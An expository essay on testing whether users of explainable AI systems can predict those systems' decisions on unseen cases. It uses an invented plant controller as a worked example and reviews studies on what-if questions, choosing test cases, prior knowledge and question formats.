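# Testing whether users of explainable AI understand it beyond the task they were trained on

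## What a generalisation test measures

Explainable AI is the branch of AI research that tries to make the decisions of AI systems understandable to people. It usually deals with machine-learning models that sort, score or recommend, and that are too complicated for a person to follow directly. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, note that much of the machine-learning literature uses the term only for explaining the reasons behind a model's decisions, while a broader use covers anything that makes a model transparent, including facts about its data and performance. An explanation may be a sentence, a rule, a chart of the inputs that most affected the decision, or a similar case.

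People who work with an explainable AI system form a mental model of it, a picture of how it works that they use to predict and explain what it does. Researchers can't observe a mental model directly, so they infer it from what people do and say. A generalisation test is one way to do this. The user first practises a task, or studies a set of decisions, with the system's explanations available. This is the trained task. The tester then removes the explanations and asks about unseen cases, which are combinations of inputs that the user did not meet while learning. A what-if question asks what the system would decide for given inputs. A why question asks for the reasons behind a decision, and a why-not question asks why the system did not decide something else. Simulatability is how well a person can predict a system's outputs.

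*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) shows the basic procedure. In this experiment, 189 people in the United States were asked to choose the best age at which to claim Social Security, the American state pension, for a series of hypothetical people. Everyone made ten practice decisions and saw the correct ages after each. One third of the participants also read explanations with real information about the underlying calculation, one third read explanations that looked informative but added nothing, and one third read none, so that the effect of the explanations could be separated from the effect of practice. All participants then worked through ten new scenarios without explanations.

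The people who had read informative explanations made smaller errors on the new scenarios than those who had read the empty ones. They also made smaller errors than the group with no explanations, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = .07). They earned significantly higher accuracy bonuses than either other group. Participants rated the empty explanations just as satisfying as the informative ones, which is a good reason not to rely on asking people whether they understand. Participants still saw their errors after each test answer, so the results may also reflect some learning during the test.

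Other research shows a similar gap between what users think of explanations and what they learn from them. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) reviews studies of counterfactual explanations, which tell a user what change to the inputs would have altered a decision. Users consistently favour these explanations in self-reports, but studies that measured understanding objectively have conflicting results on whether they help.

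### An invented plant controller

A small invented system makes the procedure easier to follow, and it will serve for all the worked examples. No such controller exists. It reads a water level from 0 to 100 and a temperature from 0 to 400, and it applies three rules in order:

1. If the water level is at or below 25, add water.
2. Otherwise, if the temperature is above 320, lower the safety rods, which stops the nuclear reaction.
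3. Otherwise, wait.

Suppose a user practises on three cases. At water 10 and temperature 200, the controller adds water, and the screen shows that this is because the water level is at or below 25. At water 60 and temperature 350, it lowers the rods because the water is above 25 and the temperature is above 320. At water 60 and temperature 200, it waits. The tester then removes the explanations and asks what the controller would do at water 10 and temperature 350. The user has seen both values, but never together. The correct answer is "add water" because the water rule comes first.

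The same item becomes a counterfactual question if it is worded as a change to a case from practice, such as "the water was at 10 and the temperature at 200; what if the temperature had been 350?" A why-not question about it would be "why did the controller not lower the rods at that temperature?"

### Performance, rules and generalisation

In the Social Security study, the correct age was defined as the age the calculator gave, so doing the task well was the same as predicting the system. Usually the two differ. A user may run a plant well by methods its controller never uses, or predict exactly how a bad controller will go wrong.

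Matarese, Rea and Sciutti (2023), in *How much informative is your XAI?*, proposed a way of keeping these apart, for an assessment in which novices learn to run a simulated nuclear plant beside a humanoid robot. They separate three kinds of objective measure:

- Task performance, such as the user's final score.
- Knowledge of rules, such as the number of rules the user has learned, the number of requests and interactions it took, and the number of correct answers on a test afterwards.
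- Generalisation, such as how many what-if questions the user gets right when asked what the robot would decide with the plant in a given state.

They would also collect users' satisfaction and their feelings about the robot, but as subjective measures.

For rule knowledge they offer a formula. They call the result "information power", and for one user it is

IP = a × Σⱼ γⱼ (lⱼ / rⱼ)

where rⱼ is the number of rules that concern input j, lⱼ is the number of those rules that the user has learned, γⱼ is the weight of that input (the weights add up to 1), and a is the accuracy of the AI model. Averaging over users gives a score for the system. Take the invented controller, count one rule for water and one for temperature, weight them equally and let the accuracy be 1. A user who has learned only the water rule scores 1 × (½ × 1 + ½ × 0) = 0.5.

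The formula's accuracy term lowers the score of a poor system even if its users have learned every rule it follows. That may be sensible for rating a system, but it is odd as a measure of what somebody knows. With an accuracy of 0.8, the same knowledge of the water rule would score 0.4. The formula also has no separate term for what-if answers, which can be inconsistent with the count of rules. Unless the tester counts the order of the rules as a rule in its own right, a user who knows both thresholds but has not grasped that the water rule comes first scores a full 1, and may still answer "lower the rods" at water 10 and temperature 350.

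Matarese and colleagues are not quite consistent about prediction. They list users' ability to predict the AI's decisions among the indirect measures that the field has relied on too heavily, but then measure generalisation by asking users to predict the robot's decisions. Prediction is indirect evidence of a user's mental model even on unseen cases, but there are fewer ways to get those cases right without understanding the AI.

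### How people do well without understanding

The simplest way to perform well without understanding the controller is to copy it. If the controller displays its suggestion at every step, a user who always accepts it will run the plant as well as the controller does without learning any of its thresholds. Explanations can encourage this copying. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 1,500 participants in which people who saw an explanation with each recommendation were more likely to accept the AI's decisions, including the wrong ones. Removing the system's help before the test prevents users from passing by copying.

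Memory is harder to rule out, because a user could memorise the three practice cases as separate facts and answer perfectly whenever one came up again. The National Research Council's *In the Mind's Eye* (1991), a review of research on training, notes that performance during training may rest on rote memory, or on cues peculiar to the training, even when little has been learned. Repeating the practice cases with the explanations switched off would therefore give only weak evidence of understanding.

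Accurate predictions may also come partly from users' intuition about the subject, so *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) supplements prediction accuracy with questions about the model's logic and weak spots. In the invented plant, almost anyone would guess that the controller adds water when water is low. But common sense does not supply the figure of 25 or clearly indicate what happens when the plant is both dry and hot.

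Psychologists found decades ago that people can become skilled at a task without being able to explain it. *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge* (Berry and Broadbent, 1984) reports three experiments in which people learned to control computer-simulated systems and then filled in a written questionnaire. Practice significantly improved their control but had no effect on their ability to answer questions about the system. They may still have learned something about how it worked that was hard to write down. Another possible explanation is that a skilled operator keeps the system within a narrow range of states and so sees less of how it behaves outside that range.

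In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) propose that good explanations lead to a good mental model, which leads to appropriate trust and good performance. If so, a performance score should also reflect the quality of the mental model, but they treat this as a hypothesis for each study to check. They suggest giving a separate mental-model task to perhaps 10 or 12 representative participants. If the results agree with performance, later studies might use performance as a stand-in for the mental-model task.

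Hoffman and colleagues list many tasks for testing a user's understanding. Users can think aloud while working, draw a diagram of the system, find the errors in a faulty explanation, or predict what the system will do in test cases. Hoffman and colleagues advise using more than one task because the results do not always agree. In one study they cite, people who drew adequate diagrams did not predict any better. For answers in words, they propose splitting the user's account and an expert's into single statements and comparing the two. They suggest that the percentage of the user's statements that also appear in the expert's account may indicate completeness, but a user who gave only one statement would score 100% if the expert's account included it. Measuring completeness requires the percentage of the expert's statements that appear in the user's account.

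### What-if questions and explanation

One reason for asking about altered inputs comes from the philosophy of science. James Woodward, a philosopher in that field, holds that to explain an outcome is to show what it depends on, and so to answer what he calls "what-if-things-had-been-different questions". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) describes a version of this account in which an explanation combines a true causal generalisation with the actual starting conditions. Together, these must yield the outcome and show how it would change if the conditions changed.

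The controller fits this account. The generalisation is the ordered list of rules, the conditions are water 10 and temperature 200, and the outcome is that the controller adds water. Under the same rules, it would have waited if the water had been at 60. The account also shows why some true statements explain nothing. The colour of a wire does not help explain the electric field around it, because changing the colour would not change the field. Similarly, if the invented plant had a blue control panel, the panel's colour would not help explain why the controller adds water.

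Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, add an account of depth. Their example is a plant of the other sort, whose height Y depends on water X₁ and fertiliser X₂:

Y = a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + U

with U standing for unknown sources of error. If the formula correctly gives the change in height for some changes in water and fertiliser, it explains, though shallowly, because it will fail for many other changes. A theory of how plants grow would hold over a wider range and so explain more deeply. The generality that matters to them is about the same object under other conditions, and other objects of the same type matter much less. A generalisation test has this form too: one system, with its inputs changed.

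Hitchcock and Woodward's treatment of range is useful for thinking about learners. Suppose a user practises only at temperatures below 320 and learns the rule "add water when it is low, otherwise wait". That rule is correct for every case the user has seen, but it fails when water is 60 and temperature is 350. Hitchcock and Woodward also consider a formula rigged to give correct values at a few scattered points and wrong values everywhere between, and they deny that it explains anything. A user who has memorised separate cases is in much the same position.

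Matarese and colleagues do not cite Woodward, and he writes about explanations in science, so applying his criterion to people extends it. The extension looks reasonable, and it avoids one objection to his view. Critics say that if explanations are better the more such questions they answer, the most detailed one is always the best. By that standard, a printout of every number inside a model would be an excellent explanation. A generalisation test counts only the answers a person can produce, and few people could produce any from the printout.

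### Retention and transfer

Educational psychologists use a similar test. In *The Cambridge Handbook of Multimedia Learning*, Mayer distinguishes remembering, which a retention test measures, from understanding, which a transfer test measures. In a retention test, learners reproduce the material or recognise it in a multiple-choice question. In a transfer test, they solve problems that the material did not explicitly contain. After a lesson about a device, for example, learners might write down all they can remember as a retention test, then suggest ways to make the device more reliable as a transfer test.

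A question about a rule may therefore test only retention. If the controller's explanations printed the figure 25 during practice, a user can answer "At what water level does the controller add water?" from memory, without being able to apply the figure. A what-if question about the unseen case at water 10 and temperature 350 requires transfer, but only a modest kind, because users just have to apply the rules to new numbers, whereas learners in Mayer's example have to invent improvements.

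The National Research Council defines retention and transfer a little differently. Retention is later performance of the same task under essentially the same conditions, and transfer is performance when the task or the setting has changed. The council adds that conditions never match exactly, so retention is really a special case of transfer. Novelty is therefore a matter of degree. If a user practised with water at 10 and temperature at 200, a case with water at 11 and the same temperature is strictly unseen, but a right answer would be weak evidence of anything beyond memory.

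### Questions from users and questions from testers

The what-if and why questions in a test can be confused with those that users ask systems. Liao and colleagues compiled a bank of questions people might ask about an AI system and used it in interviews with 20 design practitioners at IBM. The bank, which draws partly on earlier question types from Lim and colleagues, includes why, why not, what if, and "how to be that", meaning what would have to change for a different result. Users ask these questions because they don't know the answer, and the system or its designers ought to supply it.

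In a generalisation test, the tester asks the user what the system would decide. The tester already knows the answer, and the user's reply is the data. Users can also put questions to the system in the same study. In the assessment that Matarese and colleagues designed, users ask the robot what it would do and why during the learning phase, and afterwards answer what-if questions about its decisions. *Let people fail!* (Matarese, Rea and colleagues, 2024) reports their later experiment, which put a period of unaided work between the learning and the test. In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), interviewees put questions to a conversational explainer and also had to predict an AI system's score for a second applicant from explanations about the first. That prediction resembles a what-if question, except that the explanations were still in view.

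The form of a question affects how much a right answer shows about a user's understanding. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) sorts the questions researchers use to probe mental models into fact, prediction and articulation questions, the last of which ask the user to explain in free text. It also warns that multiple-choice answers can overstate understanding, since people may recognise an answer they could not have produced, or guess. The invented controller has only three possible actions, so a user who guesses at random will be right a third of the time. Hoffman and colleagues recommend that users give a confidence rating with each prediction and justify it in their own words. A user who answers "add water" at water 10 and temperature 350 "because hot plants need cooling" has chosen the right action without learning the rule.

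## Choosing what users should learn and which cases to hold back

The right answer to a question about an unseen case can be either what the AI system would decide or what is true, or would be best, in the world where the system acts. The two answers agree when the system is right, but can differ when it makes a mistake or leaves out something that matters. A tester has to choose between them before writing any questions, because the choice determines how to score every reply.

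### The AI or the world

Suppose the engineers at the invented plant have concluded that heat is always the more urgent danger, and that the rods should go down whenever the temperature is above 320. At water 15 and temperature 360, the controller will still add water because its water rule comes first. A user who answers "lower the rods" has correctly identified what the plant needs but mispredicted what the controller will do. The same problem arises when the controller lacks relevant information. It reads only the water level and the temperature, so at water 10 it decides to add water even if the pump has failed and the plant needs a mechanic.

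The correct answers to questions about the AI are easier to establish. The tester runs the system on each test case, or works through its rules by hand, and records the output even when it is wrong. The tester has to use the same version of the system that the users learned from, since a retrained model may give different outputs. Correct answers to questions about the world need an independent source, such as a measured outcome, an accepted formula or a panel of experts.

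Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, used both kinds of question. Their participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a statistical model. For each of twelve apartments they had not seen before, they guessed the model's prediction, saw the prediction, and then estimated the actual sale price. Ten of the apartments were typical, but the last two had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high. In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, people who saw the workings of a model with only two inputs were the best at guessing its predictions. Yet people who saw a model's workings were less likely to correct its prices for the two odd apartments than people who did not. A tester who had asked only about the model would have missed this. However, the model stayed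 on the screen while participants guessed, so the guesses show how well people could work out its output, not what they had retained.

What users should learn depends on what the explanations are for. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, give the example of a person with diabetes who uses an app to estimate blood sugar. Ideally, this person gets better at estimating their own blood sugar without the app, which requires knowledge of the world. Someone who has to notice when the app is about to make a mistake needs knowledge of the app. A generalisation test of whether users understand an AI system should therefore mark their answers against what the system does. Questions about the world are still worth adding, but the tester should score them separately.

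Each question should make clear whether participants are to predict the app's output or judge the actual case. Warren and colleagues taught people about SafeLimit, a simulated app that judges whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. Their test questions included "Given this person's WEIGHT, please make a judgment about their blood alcohol level." This reads as a question about the person, but the researchers scored the answers against the app's output. The ambiguity mattered little in that study because the app applied the Widmark formula, a common way of approximating blood alcohol, and the study had no other standard of truth. If the app had made mistakes, the same wording would have left participants unsure whether to give the app's answer or the correct one. Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence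 decisions*, used a version of the same app and asked explicitly for "the app's prediction".

Even with clear wording, people confuse the AI's judgement with their own. In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching*, Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) asked people to predict how an AI system would classify images. Without explanations, participants expected the AI to classify the images as they would themselves. Explanations improved their predictions by moving participants away from this belief. The researchers generated the explanations by Bayesian teaching, which evaluates an explanation by how far it shifts the learner's conclusions towards a chosen goal.

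People can also apply what they learn about an AI system to the world itself. In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* (Tešić and Hahn, 2022), 93 participants advised a friend called Tom on how to raise his salary. One group heard nothing about AI. Another learned that an AI system had predicted a salary below £30,000 for him. The third also read counterfactual explanations, for example that the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had rented a penthouse. People who read the explanations were more willing than either other group to recommend such steps to earn more. They did not rate the factors as significantly better predictors of salary than people who had seen only the prediction, so the explanations had changed their view of causes. In a second experiment, a reminder that AI systems capture correlations and not necessarily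 causes weakened the effect. A user could therefore predict a salary system's outputs perfectly and still form false beliefs about salaries.

To distinguish knowledge of the AI from knowledge of the world, a test needs cases where the AI's answer differs from the true one. If a model is right 83% of the time and a test samples its decisions at random, a user who knows the subject perfectly but knows nothing about the model will score about 83%. One of the models that Hase and Bansal (2020) used in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, which predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, had roughly this accuracy. They chose test cases so that correct and incorrect decisions of each type were equally common, and checked that participants understood this. Someone who always gives the true answer then scores 50%, the same as a coin toss. However, half the test cases are now mistakes, compared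 with about one in six of the model's decisions in ordinary use, so the score does not estimate how often a user would predict the model correctly from day to day.

### Close cases, new combinations and extreme values

A tester who wants users to learn about the AI has to decide how the test cases should differ from the learning cases, the ones users see with explanations. The table has three learning cases for the invented controller and three possible test cases. The last column shows the decisions of a rival controller that has the same two thresholds but checks the temperature before the water.

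| Case | Water | Temperature | The controller | The rival, temperature first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 10 | 250 | Add water | Add water |
| Learning | 60 | 350 | Lower rods | Lower rods |
| Learning | 60 | 250 | Wait | Wait |
| Test: close to a seen case | 20 | 240 | Add water | Add water |
| Test: new combination | 15 | 360 | Add water | Lower rods |
| Test: outside the range seen | 95 | 395 | Lower rods | Lower rods |

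A correct answer at water 20 and temperature 240 is weak evidence of understanding, since a user could also reach it by remembering the similar learning case or using common sense. A wrong answer is more informative, because a user who gets this case wrong has probably retained almost nothing or misread the question. One or two such cases are useful as a check.

A close case is much harder to get right by comparing it with the nearest learning case if a threshold lies between the two. For example, a case with water at 28 and temperature at 250 is nearer to the learning case with water at 10 than to the one with water at 60, but the controller waits. A user who copies the nearest case will wrongly answer "add water", and only a user who has learned that the threshold is 25 has a good reason to answer "wait".

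The case at water 15 and temperature 360 combines low water with high temperature, which users have met only separately. (The exact values are also new, and 360 is slightly hotter than anything in the learning cases. A strict tester could use water 10 and temperature 350, which users have already seen.) Knowing the two thresholds is not enough to predict the decision in this case. The two controllers disagree here but make identical decisions in all three learning cases, so users cannot tell from those decisions which controller is the real one, and can only guess unless they are told which rule comes first.

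Whether users have been told the order depends on the explanation they saw for the lowered rods at water 60 and temperature 350. "Because the temperature is above 320" would be true of both controllers, so it does not reveal the order. "Because the water is above 25 and the temperature is above 320" reveals it by implying that the controller lowers the rods only once the water is high enough. A tester should check that the explanations contain the information each new combination requires. If they do not, the item belongs with the questions that an explanation cannot settle, and a correct answer to it should not count as evidence of understanding.

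Adding more cases of this type does not rule out luck. Every case that is both dry and hot has the same answer, so a user who guesses the right order once will get all of them right. A why question is a better way to tell a lucky guess from knowledge.

Water 95 and temperature 395 both lie well beyond the values in the learning cases, yet this item is easy, so unfamiliar cases are not necessarily demanding. The real controller and its rival both lower the rods. A user who copies the closest learning case, at water 60 and temperature 350, will also predict this, as will anyone who thinks that a very hot reactor needs shutting down. The item does test whether users expect the rules to hold at extreme values. A user might reasonably suspect that a nearly full tank triggers a separate rule for draining water, and the three learning cases don't exclude that. The item is therefore fair only if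 the explanations made clear that the controller has no other rules.

Asking users to predict the AI's output also has the advantage that a correct answer always exists, even for extreme or unnatural inputs. Hase and Bansal tested people on a model that classified film reviews as positive or negative, using reviews in which software had replaced some of the words. One became "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events." No real reviewer would write this, and it is hard to say whether it is praise, but the model classified it as negative, so there was an answer to predict. Hase and Bansal accept that many of their altered reviews were unlike real ones. They defend using them because a model will still respond to such inputs, and they wanted to assess all of its possible behaviour. If a test is meant to predict how well users will cope with the system at work, cases that could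 never arise there deserve less weight.

### How far test cases should lie from learning cases

There is little direct evidence on how much test cases should differ from the cases users learn from. The most relevant finding comes from a preliminary study with 80 computer science students, reported in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues, 2024). During the learning phase, students saw a model's decision about one case with explanations, then predicted its decision about a second case. The researchers first picked the second case at random, but concluded that the two cases differed so much that students struggled to apply what they had just learned. For the main study, which compared a dialogue with a static report, they made each second case by changing one to three features of the first. They balanced changes that altered the model's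 decision against changes that did not. They also caution that test cases that are too similar may make the task too simple.

This is a reason to avoid an entirely random choice, but a weak basis for a general rule. Mindlin and colleagues do not report how students scored at different distances. They also switched to an easier subject and to mostly non-numerical features after the preliminary study, so it is unclear how much distance alone mattered. Failure on distant cases may also be a real result, because a generalisation test should show when explanations of one decision do not help people predict the next randomly chosen one.

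The better argument for keeping some cases close is that when everyone scores near chance, the tester cannot tell people who learned something from people who learned nothing. Including cases at several distances avoids this problem, and reporting the scores for each distance shows differences that a single average would hide. If users do well at water 20 and temperature 240 but fail at water 15 and temperature 360, they have learned the water rule but not its priority.

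Distance from the decision boundary, the line where the system's decision changes, also matters when choosing cases. To account for it, Warren and colleagues generated 2,000 cases with the Widmark formula, picked one at random and changed a single feature until the result crossed the legal limit. They changed weight in steps of 15 kilograms, drinking time in steps of 15 minutes and alcohol in steps of one unit. For gender and whether the person had eaten, they swapped one value for the other. If the result still did not cross the limit, they drew another case. This gave them 16 cases for each of five features, half over the limit and half under.

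They split these 80 cases into two sets of 40. Half of the 127 participants learned from one set and took the test on the other, and the rest did the reverse. Without this simple precaution, a test set that was easier than the learning set could make it look as if people had improved.

The type of input also seems to matter. Participants predicted more accurately on questions about gender or stomach fullness than on questions about weight or drinking time. Between the learning phase and the test, they improved on gender and stomach fullness, but not on weight, drinking time or units of alcohol. The improvement did not depend on which explanations people had read, so it probably came from practice. Warren and colleagues suspect that the number of different values explains the difference between inputs, since their materials contained 60 drinking times and 36 weights but only two values each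 for gender and stomach fullness. The students in Mindlin and colleagues' preliminary study had similar difficulty with numbers, because the thresholds varied from case to case and were hard to memorise.

By that standard, the invented controller is easy to learn. Its inputs are numbers, but the thresholds of 25 and 320 are fixed. In SafeLimit, by contrast, the amount of alcohol that puts someone over the limit depends on their weight, their gender, how long they have been drinking and whether they have eaten. A tester who compares two systems, or two sets of questions about one system, should check that both contain similar proportions of each type of input.

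### What users already know

Users' intuition about the subject can raise their scores, but it can also lower them if the AI behaves differently from what they expect. Celar and Byrne showed both effects by presenting the same cases in a familiar and an unfamiliar form.

The familiar form was SafeLimit. The unfamiliar form was ChemSafe, an invented app that judges whether a chemical is safe to handle. Units of alcohol became pH, drinking time became exposure duration, and a full or empty stomach became one of two codes for a PNEC rating. Only the names of the inputs changed, and their values and the app's logic stayed the same, so a person with no prior knowledge would find both apps equally hard.

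Each of the four experiments had two parts. In the first, participants saw 16 cases with the app's decision and an explanation, and rated how helpful the explanation was. Some read counterfactual explanations, such as that Zoe would have been over the limit if she had drunk more units. Others read causal ones, such as that she was under the limit because she drank few units. In the second, they judged 16 new cases, with no decisions or explanations, and rated their confidence. All the cases were near the limit of 0.08%, with estimated blood alcohol between 0.06% and 0.09%, and half were over it.

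The experiments differed in whether the app was right and in what participants had to do with the new cases. The percentages show how often their answers matched the app's decision. Guessing would give 50%.

| Experiment | Participants | App's decisions | Task in the test | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 177 | Correct | Predict the app | 66% | 56% |
| 2 | 173 | Correct | Make one's own decision | 63% | 57% |
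| 3a | 184 | Reversed | Predict the app | 42% | 52% |
| 3b | 186 | Reversed | Make one's own decision | 43% | 53% |

In Experiment 1, participants predicted SafeLimit's outputs significantly better than ChemSafe's and were more confident in those predictions. They rated counterfactual explanations as more helpful than causal ones, but predicted the app's outputs equally well with either type.

In Experiment 2, participants imagined that the details described themselves and said whether they would be prepared to drive or to handle the chemical. Familiarity helped again. This time, people who had read counterfactual explanations matched the app more often overall, but the advantage appeared only when the app's verdict was "under the limit" or "safe". Causal explanations worked better for the bad verdicts. Celar and Byrne suggest that an explanation has more effect when it explicitly mentions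 the bad outcome, which a counterfactual does when the verdict is good and a causal explanation does when it is bad.

The scoring in Experiment 2 can count caution as a failure to understand the app. A careful person who is just under the limit and decides not to drive is marked wrong, even if they know what the app would say. Celar and Byrne excluded 49 people with strong views, for instance that nobody should drive after even one drink, but milder caution may well have remained. Participants matched the app more often when it said they were over the limit, as one would expect from cautious people.

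For Experiments 3a and 3b, Celar and Byrne reversed every decision and the reasoning in every explanation, so that drinking less could put someone over the limit. They acknowledge that nobody would sell such an app. Participants predicted SafeLimit's decisions correctly 42% of the time, which is below chance, yet they remained more confident about it than about ChemSafe. After seeing 16 absurd decisions with absurd explanations, they still tended to predict the sensible answer. There were only two options and the app always chose the wrong one, so participants gave the answer that the formula supports the other 58% of the time. Celar and Byrne conclude that people relied on their own knowledge of drinking and driving rather than on what they remembered of the app.

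The averages also permit a rough estimate, which Celar and Byrne do not make themselves, of how much participants learned about each app. Suppose that prior knowledge adds p points to the score when the app is correct and subtracts p points when its decisions are reversed, while learning about the app adds q points either way. For predictions of SafeLimit,

50 + p + q = 66

50 − p + q = 42

so p is 12 and q is 4. For ChemSafe, the scores of 56 and 52 give a p of 2 and a q of 4. On this estimate people learned equally little about both apps, and the whole advantage of the familiar one came from what they knew already. The estimate is crude. Different people took part in the two experiments, and they may have learned less from an app they thought was broken. The 4 points also include anything people learned just from seeing the decisions, because all participants received explanations. It is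 still a warning against reading 66% as evidence that people understood SafeLimit.

The small amount of learning is not surprising, because the explanations told people that more alcohol or a shorter drinking time would have changed the result, but not how much more or how much shorter. Users need to know those amounts for cases close to the limit.

Testers can deal with prior knowledge in several ways. Mindlin and colleagues measured participants' intuition by having them predict cases before they saw any of the model's decisions. Testers can also disguise the subject, as with ChemSafe, and Lim and colleagues went further by moving from an exercise setting to abstract inputs. However, unfamiliar inputs can confuse users. The students in Mindlin and colleagues' preliminary study worked with medical data on diabetes, and some said they had resorted to looking things up online or guessing.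 If users can't keep track of the inputs, a low score may reflect that confusion more than the quality of the explanations.

It is often simpler to keep a familiar subject and choose cases where the AI departs from common sense. The AI can still be sensible most of the time, as the invented controller is. But at water 15 and temperature 360, many people would expect the controller to deal with the heat first. A user who correctly answers "add water" for that case, and can say why, has learned something they probably didn't know beforehand.

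In a more recent review in *Imaginative Thought*, Byrne (2026) writes that counterfactual explanations help people predict an AI system's decisions better than no explanation, but that causal explanations help just as much. The evidence for the second claim is weaker than this suggests. In Warren and colleagues' study, average accuracy over the learning phase and the test was 63.6% with counterfactual explanations, 61.4% with causal ones and 59.0% with none. Only the difference between counterfactual explanations and none was statistically significant, so the study does not establish that causal explanations helped at all. Celar and Byrne's study had no group without explanations, so it could not test this. A safer conclusion is that neither study found a reliable difference between the two types when people had to predict the AI.

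Byrne also describes experiments, unpublished at the time of her review, on whether explanations persuade people to change their minds. Participants chose between two programmes for fighting a disease, one with a certain result and one with a risky one, and then learned that an AI system recommended the opposite choice. Only about a fifth to a quarter of those who had made the typical choice switched. When the recommendation came with a counterfactual explanation, for example that outcomes in earlier cases would have been worse under the other programme, between a third and nearly half switched. Causal explanations had no such effect.

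Persuasion of this kind could explain an odd result in Celar and Byrne's experiments. In Experiment 2, counterfactual explanations brought people's own decisions closer to those of the SafeLimit app, even though such explanations had not helped people predict the app's decisions in Experiment 1. People may have become more inclined to go along with the app without knowing any more about how it worked. A test of understanding should therefore ask users what the system would decide, and treat what they would do themselves as a separate question.

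## Writing and scoring what-if questions

A tester can ask about the chosen unseen case in several ways. These require different things of the user, and some are much easier to guess than others. The table has one item of each form for the invented controller, and the last column gives the chance of getting it right by picking an answer at random.

| Form | Item | Correct answer | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|
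| Predict a new case | The water is at 15 and the temperature at 360. What will the controller do? | Add water | 1 in 3 |
| Predict after a change | At water 60 and temperature 350, the controller lowered the rods. What would it have done if the water had been at 20 and the temperature still at 350? | Add water | 1 in 3 |
| Supply an input | The water is at 60. Name a temperature at which the controller would lower the rods. | Anything above 320 | 1 in 5 |
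| Say what an action would cause | The water is at 20 and the temperature at 350. The controller adds water, which brings the level to 40 and leaves the temperature at 350. What will it do next? | Lower the rods | 1 in 3 |

To predict the system's output for a new case, the user has to check both inputs against the rules in the right order. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) calls this kind of prediction forward simulation and notes that the user's answer takes the same form as the system's output. If a system can only approve or reject loans, a user who guesses at random will be right half the time.

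A tester can also turn the item into a yes-or-no question, such as "Will the controller lower the rods at water 15 and temperature 360?", but the drawbacks usually outweigh the benefits. This format raises the chance of a lucky guess to one half and lets some users with wrong beliefs get credit. In this example, the correct answer is "no", but a user who wrongly thinks the controller will wait also answers "no".

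A question about a change to an earlier case includes the earlier decision. Users can ignore that decision and treat the altered case as new, but it may give them a hint, because they may assume that the change alters the answer. They can then rule out the earlier decision, "lower the rods", and guess between the other two actions. Testers can address this by including changes that don't affect the decision, such as moving the water from 60 to 40. Software can produce many altered cases, but testers still have to check the balance between changes that affect the decision and changes that don't.

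To supply an input, the user must work backwards from the decision. Random guessing rarely succeeds, but the item in the table is easier than its 1 in 5 chance of a correct guess suggests, because anyone who suspects that heat triggers the rods will write 400 and be right. Asking for the lowest whole-number temperature that works (321) prevents this, but a user who remembers seeing 320 on the screen can then answer from memory. An item with no solution is better: "The water is at 10. Name a temperature at which the controller would lower the rods, or write 'none'." The answer is "none" because the water rule comes first. Items of this form that do have a solution should also offer "none", so that the option doesn't give the answer away.

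To say what an action would cause, the user works out the new state of the plant and then applies the controller's rules again. The question has to state the action's physical effect, because the rules don't cover how fast the tank fills or whether cold water cools the reactor. Without that information, the question would test knowledge of power plants. Users may also expect the next action to differ from the last one, so in some questions the water level should rise only to 22, where the controller adds water again.

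Researchers use "counterfactual" for more than one form of what-if question. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), counterfactual reasoning means identifying which changes to the input would give a different output. In *A Sim2Real Approach*, the user is given the change and predicts the result. Scores on two "counterfactual" tasks may therefore not be comparable.

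### How much harder some forms are

An early comparison of forms comes from Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*. Their participants read rules that a machine-learning system had supposedly worked out about aliens, linking things like the weather and an alien's mood to the food it wanted. In a parallel version, the rules linked symptoms to medicines. The researchers chose aliens so that nobody could bring any prior knowledge. They set three tasks:

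- Simulation: given the rules and the facts about an alien, choose something that would satisfy it.
- Verification: given a recommendation as well, decide whether it would satisfy the alien.
- Counterfactual: given a change to one of the facts, decide whether the alien's satisfaction with the recommendation would change.

They recruited 900 people, 150 for each of six experiments, and analysed the 367 who passed the practice questions and did not stall for more than five minutes on any item. The table compares the other two tasks with simulation and gives the range across the six experiments. The odds are the number of right answers for each wrong one, calculated here from the study's regression weights.

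| Compared with simulation | Verification | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Extra time per correct answer | 4 to 16 seconds | 9 to 21 seconds |
| Odds of a correct answer | 1.2 to 2.5 times as high | 0.2 to 0.7 times as high |
| Rated difficulty, on a five-point scale | 0.03 to 0.17 points harder | 0.3 to 1.0 points harder |

These odds mean that a person who got 90% of simulation questions right would get between about 64% and 86% of counterfactual questions right. The extra time people took on counterfactual questions was statistically significant in five of the six experiments. Lage and colleagues suggest that people first simulated the system's answer and then did the rest of the task.

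The verification and counterfactual tasks had two possible answers each, while in simulation people ticked boxes in a list, which is harder to guess. Guessing could therefore explain the slightly higher accuracy on verification. People found the counterfactual questions harder and had low accuracy on them even though random guessing would get half of them right, so the real gap in difficulty is probably wider than the gap in raw scores.

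The results show how hard each form of question is to reason through, not whether people can generalise, because the rules stayed on the screen and each question concerned a different alien so that people would not carry anything over. The differences may be larger for users who also have to remember the rules. To find out whether a wrong answer comes from the form of the question or from not knowing the rule, a tester can ask about the same values twice, far apart in the test, once as a new case and once as a change. Users who get the new case right and the change wrong probably know the rule.

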